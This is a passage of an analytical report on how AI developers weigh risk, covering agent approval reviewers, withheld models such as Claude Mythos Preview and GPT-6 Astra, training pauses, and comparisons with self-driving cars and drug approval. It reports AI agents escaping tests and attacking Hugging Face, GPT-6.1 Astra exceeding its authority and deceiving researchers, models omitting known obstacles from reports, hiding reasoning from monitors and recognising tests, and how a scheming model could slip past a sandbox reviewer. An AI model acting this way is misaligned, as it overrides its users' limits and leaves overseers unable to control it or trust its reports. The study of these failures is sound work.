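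But needless blocks also add up, and 20 blocks in a session return the agent to manual approval. The first stage alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 when the second stage is included. Frequent interruptions led people to switch off the prompts before, so a stricter reviewer could protect fewer people. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where mistakes could damage important systems.

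In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer's instructions resemble Buchak's principle: they treat every action as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, should not permit the agent to delete versions of the code that colleagues share. But the reviewer sometimes treated a vague request, or one earlier approval, as consent to something much more drastic. An agent that infers its user's attitude to risk from a few remarks could make the same mistake.

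A model that hid its intentions could also evade OpenAI's reviewer. It could present a harmful request as harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, because the reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore do not present the reviewer as protection against scheming models. If a model is untrustworthy, its developer may have no safe setting to offer, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

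Users' own employers may be more cautious than either developer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated approving requests, but switching off the checks was too dangerous to allow for security and legal reasons. One engineer there now uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' work for him, so he accepts more risk for himself than for other people.

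### Whether to build autonomous agents at all

Some researchers think developers should not build the most autonomous agents, even with added checks. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as they hand more control to an agent. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits people have set. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, though they add that the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on how people are involved.

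Benefits can grow with autonomy as well as risk, so more risk alone is not a reason to stop increasing autonomy. The argument for stopping works if the benefits level off while the harm keeps rising. The invented figures below illustrate this for the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who only watches.

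| User's role | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit | Net benefit if harm counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 30 | 1 | 29 | 28 |
| Collaborator | 60 | 4 | 56 | 52 |
| Consultant | 80 | 15 | 65 | 50 |
| Approver | 95 | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Observer | 100 | 70 | 30 | −40 |

With these figures, a risk-neutral developer that counts everyone's gains and losses would choose the middle level of autonomy, and one that gives harm double weight would choose the level below it. But if better safeguards cut the expected harm at every level by 90 per cent, full autonomy would become the best choice for the risk-neutral developer, with a net benefit of 93. The case against full autonomy is therefore strongest when it is limited to today's safeguards.

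The evidence on approval requests complicates the case for semi-autonomous agents. A person who approves 97 per cent of an agent's actions has control in principle but may not be using it. Keeping people involved reduces the danger only if they have the time and information to refuse requests.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building AI without agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments.

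A non-agentic system could also act as a guardrail for agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex do something similar, but without an explicit probability. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and that choice would depend on their attitude to risk. If an action would bring a benefit of 10 but might cause a harm of 10,000, a risk-neutral developer would block it when the chance of harm was above about 0.1 per cent, and a developer who gave harm double weight would block it above about 0.05 per cent.

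The main reply to both proposals is that people want agents because they act. A system that only answers questions could tell a business which invoices look suspicious, but an employee would still have to pay the rest. Trębacz and colleagues make the same complaint about approval requests, since a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. (The most productive engineers may simply have been the first to adopt it.)

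Greater autonomy has not obviously made agents' work worse. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. However, a higher success rate does not show that an agent is safe, and people may intervene less because they have stopped checking.

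How much value a developer gives up by not letting an AI system act on its own depends on the task. A scientist who wants to know which of several drugs is most likely to succeed may get most of the value from the answer, because people will run the trial anyway. But a business that wants to process 10,000 invoices overnight gets little from the system's answers unless something acts on them.

A non-agentic system might also become part of an agent. A customer could write a short program that queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports the result and repeats the process. The combination would be an agent, even though the system itself only answers questions. A developer that chose a non-agentic design out of caution would also have to control what its customers connected to the system.

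## Which capabilities developers have withheld, restricted or delayed

A developer has at least five options besides releasing a model to everyone or abandoning it. It can delay the release, give the model only to selected users, sell the public a reduced version, keep the model for its own staff, or stop training more capable models. These options guard against different dangers, so a developer's choice suggests what it is worried about.

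| Option | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Faults that more testing would find | Faults that the tests miss | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 |
| Selected users | Misuse by the public | Misuse by the selected users, or theft from them | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Reduced public version | The most harmful requests | Users who get round the filters | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
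| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | The model's own unauthorised actions | Anthropic's "Model 2", August 2026 |
| No further training | New models that are harder to control | Models that already exist, including rivals' | OpenAI's pause, September 2026 |

### GPT-2 and the open-weight model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce convincing fake news. OpenAI released larger and larger versions from May, and the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never occurred, probably in part because alternatives had become available by then.

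This does not show that OpenAI was wrong to wait, because even if it had put the chance of serious harm at 10 per cent, it should have expected none nine times out of ten. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made a better criticism in 2019, that other people could easily replicate the work. If so, withholding the model would protect the public only until somebody copied it.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI see how people used each version before publishing a larger one. Some researchers dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's warnings about the model did bring it publicity, but they would have done so whether or not they were sincere.

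In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model. Developers publish the parameters of such models, so anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and train away their safeguards. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. The company released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than four weeks later. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe training gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biological and cyber tasks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, an existing model that OpenAI had placed below its High level in both areas.

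Of all the cases, this one looks most like waiting for information. OpenAI could not undo the release, it had a question that tests could help answer, and it went ahead once the answer was reassuring. A risk-neutral developer would probably have done the same, since the delay cost only a few weeks. (OpenAI may also have used the time to improve the model, which would have been worth doing for commercial reasons.)

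### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced only two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it.

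Anthropic said in the model's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, that it would not make the model generally available because of this large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The restriction therefore cost it up to $104 million, plus whatever it would have earned from selling the model to everyone else.

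Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. It also compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients into more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times greater.

Most of the harm that Anthropic described would have fallen on outsiders. When it later gave more organisations access, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Even if the harm were only $10 a person, the total would be $1 billion, mostly to people who had never dealt with Anthropic. Such an attack could have led to lawsuits and new regulation, so a developer that considered only its own losses would have had some reason to withhold the model, but a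 weaker reason than a developer that considered everyone's losses.

Besides giving developers time to learn more about the danger, the delay could make the eventual release safer. If, for example, the partners fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, 39 per cent of the flaws would be left for attackers to find after nine weeks. Anthropic also expected to learn something, because it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

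Publicity was an obvious commercial motive. The software developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified in this case and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Some independent evidence for his view came from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system. He said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor until about a month earlier, when they suddenly improved. He was talking about AI tools in general, so his experience supports the idea that such tools were improving more than it supports Anthropic's claims about this model.

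On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The same day, it gave selected users Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

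This change of mind could reflect better safeguards, which Anthropic had said it was waiting for, or commercial pressure. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model in April, although it too planned to offer the model only to a small set of companies at first. An equally cautious rival puts less pressure on a developer than one that sells to everybody, so competition alone probably doesn't explain the timing.

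A restriction may reflect government officials' attitude to risk as well as the developer's. By the end of June, the US government was involved in decisions about who could use the most advanced models. Some investors and executives complained that these decisions were made case by case and wanted clear rules instead. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

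### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached that level. It said it would still release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI launched the model within days.

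The timing suggests that OpenAI's estimate of the danger had risen. In July its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said this began a broader shift in how AI developers thought about scaling up their models safely. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that the commentator Andrew Curran dates the shift among people he knows at these companies to June, before the attack, and attributes it to what they saw in internal tests.

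A single incident can greatly change a company's estimate of a risk without changing its attitude to risk. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its agents would escape from one test in 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that they would escape from one in 20. If an agent escapes in the next test, the company should raise the probability of the worse case from 10 to 85 per cent. A risk-neutral company might then delay a model that it would have released before the test.

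Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. But the companies had different models and had seen different failures, so the contrast does not show that OpenAI had become more risk-averse than Anthropic.

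OpenAI also had a commercial reason to divide Astra in this way. Both companies were considering stock market listings, and needed to convince investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI could address the governments' main worry by restricting the cyber features, while still selling the model for most other work.

A reduced version of a model still contains the dangerous capability, behind filters that somebody may get round. OpenAI found this problem in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which also reached the Critical level. Tests showed that the new model was easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI changed which requests the model refuses. The company also tightened access to the less restricted versions, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

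### GPT-6.1 Astra and "laziness"

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. Beaumont called this a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while Moon (2026) called it a cancellation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI did not release the model under that name, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

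OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks it was given and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Gangwar writes that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its authority and in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", where a lazy agent is one that gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

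An agent booking a flight may be locked out of the company's travel account. It could report the problem and stop, but a persistent agent might try another airline, which is probably what the user wants, or search a colleague's files for a password. Both are ways around the obstacle, so training an agent to persist can encourage forbidden solutions along with permitted ones.

In an invented example, an agent meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks. In 90 of them there is a permitted way round it, and in the other ten there is only a forbidden one. The results below assume that finishing a task properly adds 1 to the score and each forbidden action subtracts h.

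| Agent's response to an obstacle | Tasks finished properly | Forbidden actions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continues | 90 | 10 | 90 − 10h |
| Judges correctly 90 per cent of the time | 81 | 1 | 81 − h |

If the agent can only stop or continue, a risk-neutral developer wants it to continue as long as a forbidden action does less than nine times as much harm as a finished task does good. An agent with good judgement is better than one that always stops, as long as the harm is less than 81 times the good. The conflict between scope and laziness therefore comes partly from poor judgement. A developer can reduce it by teaching the agent to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, but cannot remove it completely while the agent still makes mistakes. If one forbidden action could wipe out a company's records, even an agent with good judgement should stop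 more often.

OpenAI's advice to customers on when GPT-6.2 Astra should act without asking depends partly on whether the agent can undo the action. The suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. This check gives up some speed, but only where continuing could do lasting damage. The model should also stop if the task grows a lot or if the user has to make a decision. When the user's intention is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait.

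It is less clear that OpenAI solved the second problem, honest reporting. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it described its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on what it calls "blocker deception". Poor communication with users was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it released a successor that was worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. OpenAI may have required only that the new model be about as safe overall as the old one.

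Customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI may have revised its estimate of the danger, since it was responding to particular test results. It may also have simply been concerned about the product, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had a reason not to wait too long, because it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's shares began trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes.

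### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it said it had halted for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

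OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off the models' internet access and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

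Even a risk-neutral company would choose such a pause if the expected savings exceeded the cost. Suppose each day costs the company $10 million, and the repairs cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 5 to 2.5 per cent. An eleven-day pause would cost $110 million and reduce the expected loss by $125 million. The case for pausing would be stronger if the company also counted harm to outsiders, which is hard for OpenAI to ignore because it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

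The September pause also covered OpenAI's own use of its most advanced models, so the company gave up some of its research. It could have kept using them if it had worried only about what customers might do. Pausing internal use is better evidence that OpenAI feared the models' behaviour than withholding them from the public would have been.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. This followed an accident in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Two weeks before the post, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic stopped particular kinds of training and testing but continued to use the models.

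It is harder to tell whether safety concerns caused Meta to delay its Muse model. Zuckerberg said the company had safety and security concerns, which is plausible because it had reported agents escaping from their test environments. But he was also arguing against a joint slowdown, and an example of a company restraining itself supported his case. A delay can also have more than one cause. If a model needs three more weeks of security work and five more weeks to match its competitors, the company can truthfully mention security even though the security work did not determine the release date.

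### Keeping a model inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a stronger model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. The company said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, to write software, run agents and produce data. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports the company's explanation to Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. The decision may therefore not have reflected caution.

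By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They and other researchers were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers would eventually find ways to control such models. Others were not convinced and wanted training to stop.

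Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. This makes waiting for information less useful. The test in the invoice example had to catch more than one in three accidents to be worth running. If it would otherwise catch 60 per cent, but half of the dangerous models recognise it and behave well until it is over, it catches only 30 per cent and is no longer worth running. OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

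Several employees told a journalist anonymously that they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The employees' accounts show that there is disagreement among people who work with the models, but not how common such fears are, because worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

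The main argument for internal use is that a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and can cut off the model's internet access. Some people want developers to keep the strongest models but sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics, so that the public still gets some of the benefit. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

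"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of a model. It said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Unreleased models caused some of the year's worst accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's argument. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

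When a developer uses its own model for research, it faces a risk that ordinary customers cannot create. OpenAI's system card describes how a model could alter the results of safety tests or put faults into research software. The work might look normal and cause no immediate harm, but the company would then rely on it when building the next model. Withholding the model from the public does not prevent this, and may make it more likely if staff use the model more.

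A developer that cares only about itself may also keep a model for internal use. Suppose a model would earn its developer 100 from sales and 200 by speeding up its research, but the developer expects to pay 120 in damages for customers' misuse. Releasing the model is worth 180 to the developer and keeping it internal is worth 200, so the developer withholds it, even if customers would have gained 500. It would still keep the model for internal use if the model's actions inside the company were likely to cause 300 of harm to outsiders, as long as the developer did not have to pay for that harm.

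To understand why a company has withheld a model, readers need to know how the company uses it internally. A company that keeps a model from the public but lets it write the company's own software may fear misuse, or may want an advantage over competitors. Fear of the model's own behaviour is an unlikely reason, unless the company monitors and confines the model much more strictly than a customer could.

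### Capabilities that leave no record

These cases probably give a distorted picture of developers' caution, because we know only about those that a company announced or a journalist discovered. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. Anthropic trains many other exploratory models, and outsiders would have trouble telling which it dropped for being dangerous and which for not being very good.

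Capabilities that nobody built are even harder to count. Suppose two developers each think of ten dangerous agents. The first rejects nine at the planning stage, trains one and withholds it. The second trains all ten, releases five and withholds five. The public sees one withheld agent from the first developer and five from the second, so the second seems five times as cautious, even though it released five dangerous agents and the first released none.

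The publicly known delays also tend to be short, and in most cases the developer released the model or a successor within weeks. This is partly because companies have a reason to announce a delay when customers are expecting a release, whereas a company that abandons a project early has no disappointed customers to answer to. If developers quietly give up many useful projects out of fear, the known delays could make them look less cautious than they are.

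A company could exaggerate its caution by claiming that safety was the reason for every project it abandoned. It may have dropped an AI agent for hospitals because it feared accidents, because its lawyers expected lawsuits, or because no hospital wanted to buy it. If its engineers remove material on dangerous viruses from a model's training data, the model will do worse on biology tests, and outsiders may not know whether the company weakened it deliberately.

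Records from the time of a decision would be better evidence of a developer's attitude to risk than explanations given afterwards. If a company's planning documents show that managers expected an agent to be profitable but rejected it because of a small chance of disaster, that is some evidence of risk aversion. The evidence would be stronger if the documents also included the managers' estimates of the probability and the damage, because an outsider could then work out whether a risk-neutral company would have built the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to evaluators, who could look for such documents, but only if their access covers projects that never reached training.

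## What is lost when a capability is held back

A developer may never learn how useful a capability it held back would have been. But it needs some estimate of what people lost to judge whether its caution was worthwhile.

Holding back an agent can cause four kinds of loss. Users lose whatever it would have saved or earned them, less its price. People who would never have used it can lose too, such as patients at a clinic whose staff are busy with paperwork the agent could have done. The developer loses profit and sometimes its place in the market, as Google lost its lead in chatbots. Finally, nobody learns about the faults that tests missed or the good uses that the engineers had not thought of, because these emerge only through use.

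Some of these losses are easy to count twice. If an agent is worth $500 to a clinic that would pay $200 for it, the clinic loses $300 and the developer loses $200 less its costs, so together they lose at most $500. If the clinic buys a similar agent from a competitor instead, the developer's lost profit goes to the competitor, and society may have lost very little.

### Estimating the forgone benefit

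A simple estimate of the benefit to users, before they pay for the product, is

forgone benefit = (gain per use − gain per use from the next best product) × uses per month × months of delay

Suppose a developer delays the release of an agent that files insurance claims for clinics so that it can test the agent for three more months. The agent would save $6 of staff time per claim, and clinics would use it for two million claims a month. The cost of the delay depends on what the clinics can use in the meantime.

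| What clinics use during the delay | Extra gain per claim from the delayed agent | Forgone benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | $6 | $36 million |
| Existing software that saves $2 | $4 | $24 million |
| The same software, then after a month a rival's agent that saves $5 | $4, then $1 | $12 million |
| The rival's agent from the start | $1 | $6 million |

The rival makes the delay cheaper for the clinics but more expensive for the developer. Suppose the developer would earn $1.50 a claim. The delay would cost the developer $9 million if every clinic waited for its agent, but about $40 million if half of them signed two-year contracts with the rival. A developer may therefore be most reluctant to wait when customers can turn to a rival, which is also when the public would lose least from the delay.

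The estimate also shows how much the delay must reduce the risk of an accident to be worthwhile. If only the existing software is available in the meantime, the delay costs $24 million, so the extra testing must reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by more than 2.4 percentage points. If the rival's agent is available from the start, the threshold falls to 0.6 points, provided that the rival's agent is no more dangerous.

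If a three-month delay at launch also postpones a product's growth, people lose three months of the heavy use that would have come later. That loss can be much larger than the use missed at launch, when most new products have few users. The difference matters a great deal for products that take decades to spread, such as cars.

### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compared how many people would die on the roads if self-driving cars were allowed on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, which differed in factors such as how quickly the cars improved and how quickly people bought them. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than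 half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, slightly safer cars go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and save 580,000. The later start saves 520,000 fewer lives, even though people adopt the later cars faster.

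Much of this difference comes from the assumption that cars learn by driving. The early cars become nearly perfect five years before the cautious policy lets anyone buy one. If engineers could make the cars equally safe with simulations and small test fleets, fewer people would die because of the wait. Some still would, because people replace their cars slowly and a later start leaves more human drivers on the road for decades.

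The calculation also leaves out public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between the two policies. Suppose a backlash would keep self-driving cars off the road until 2070. On RAND's figures, releasing them early would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of such a backlash was below 47 per cent. (While Kalra was working on the report, her husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced it.)

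Waymo, a self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 841 fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95 per cent.

These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check more of them than of most companies' claims about their AI. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities, and the research has passed peer review. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply to country roads.

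The figures for the worst crashes are based on few events. By March 2026, Waymo had counted 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a 94 per cent reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. Even if Waymo's true average over that distance were nine crashes, the reduction would be 82 per cent. Deaths are harder to judge because human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance, at the US average of about one death per 80 million miles. There is too little data yet to confirm RAND's estimates of lives saved.

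Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm a pause would cause. When its cars were driving four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Taking them off the road for six months would have led to about 23 more such crashes, if all the passengers had travelled in ordinary cars instead. The number would be smaller if some had taken a train, which is safer than a car.

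Waymo's record also weakens the argument that developers must release a product widely to improve it. The company has driven less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year, and its cars already seem far safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Waymo ran a small, closely watched service and learned from it much of what RAND expected developers to learn from mass sales.

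But driving on public roads has also revealed faults that Waymo's tests missed. The NTSB is investigating incidents in which Waymo's cars failed to stop properly for school buses in Austin, Texas. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but more incidents followed in January. Public driving can reveal a fault without showing engineers how to fix it, and until they fix it, every car with the same software may repeat it.

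### Approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones

Drug regulators face a similar choice. If they demand stronger evidence, they approve fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones. The usual standard in the United States allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether the same standard makes sense for every disease.

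In the 2015 version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo assign a number to the harm each mistake does to a patient. For rejecting a good drug, the number is the severity of the disease, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on how many of its patients die and how much disability the others suffer. For approving a useless drug, it is 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. They assume that the drug is as likely to work as not before the trial, and then look for the trial with the lowest expected harm.

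| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" found that the usual standard for drug trials, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass, was too cautious for 20 of the 25 diseases it studied and too lenient for the other five. The 2019 version of the paper supports the same conclusion, with an optimal threshold of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

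On these figures, a regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if, after the trial, it has more than a 9 per cent chance of working, because a patient who would otherwise die has little to lose. For prostate cancer, the chance should be above 58 per cent. Each extra patient in a trial also delays a good drug for everyone else. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

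Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated how severe a disease would have to be for the usual standard to suit it. For a trial with a 90 per cent chance of recognising a good drug, the severity is about 0.02, which makes the disease less harmful than the side effects. A regulator that applies this standard to deadly diseases gives too little weight to the good drugs it rejects, though its motive may be to avoid blame rather than risk. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market organisation, argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". Liability gives developers a similar incentive to avoid blame.

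The results depend on what share of the drugs in trials work. If half do, about 22 per cent of the drugs approved under the lenient standard for pancreatic cancer would be useless, compared with about 72 per cent if only one in ten works. The calculation does not consider that a lenient standard might also encourage companies to test weaker drugs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2026 on Bayesian methods, which combine the results of a trial with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach the guidance suggests for designing such trials is still to control how often ineffective drugs pass.

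How cautious an AI developer should be depends on what people have without the product. An agent that books restaurants replaces something people already do well, so even a modest danger may outweigh its benefits. An agent that helps diagnose patients in a region without doctors may be worth releasing with a much higher error rate. A developer that requires the same level of safety from both will be too lenient with one or too strict with the other.

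### What AI agents have added so far

Nobody has measured the benefits of AI agents as thoroughly as Waymo has measured crashes. Most of the evidence concerns software, where people's own impressions have proved unreliable. In a trial published in 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

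Later tools seem to have done better. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers who returned for a second experiment took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new participants about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. They may also understate the time saved, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment that they did not want to do without AI. The tasks for which people value a product most are therefore the hardest to include in an experiment that sometimes withholds it.

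Larger studies without random assignment find bigger effects on the amount of code. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied organisations that used the coding tool Cursor. After Cursor's agent became the default, these organisations completed 39 per cent more changes to their software, relative to the trend at organisations that did not use Cursor.

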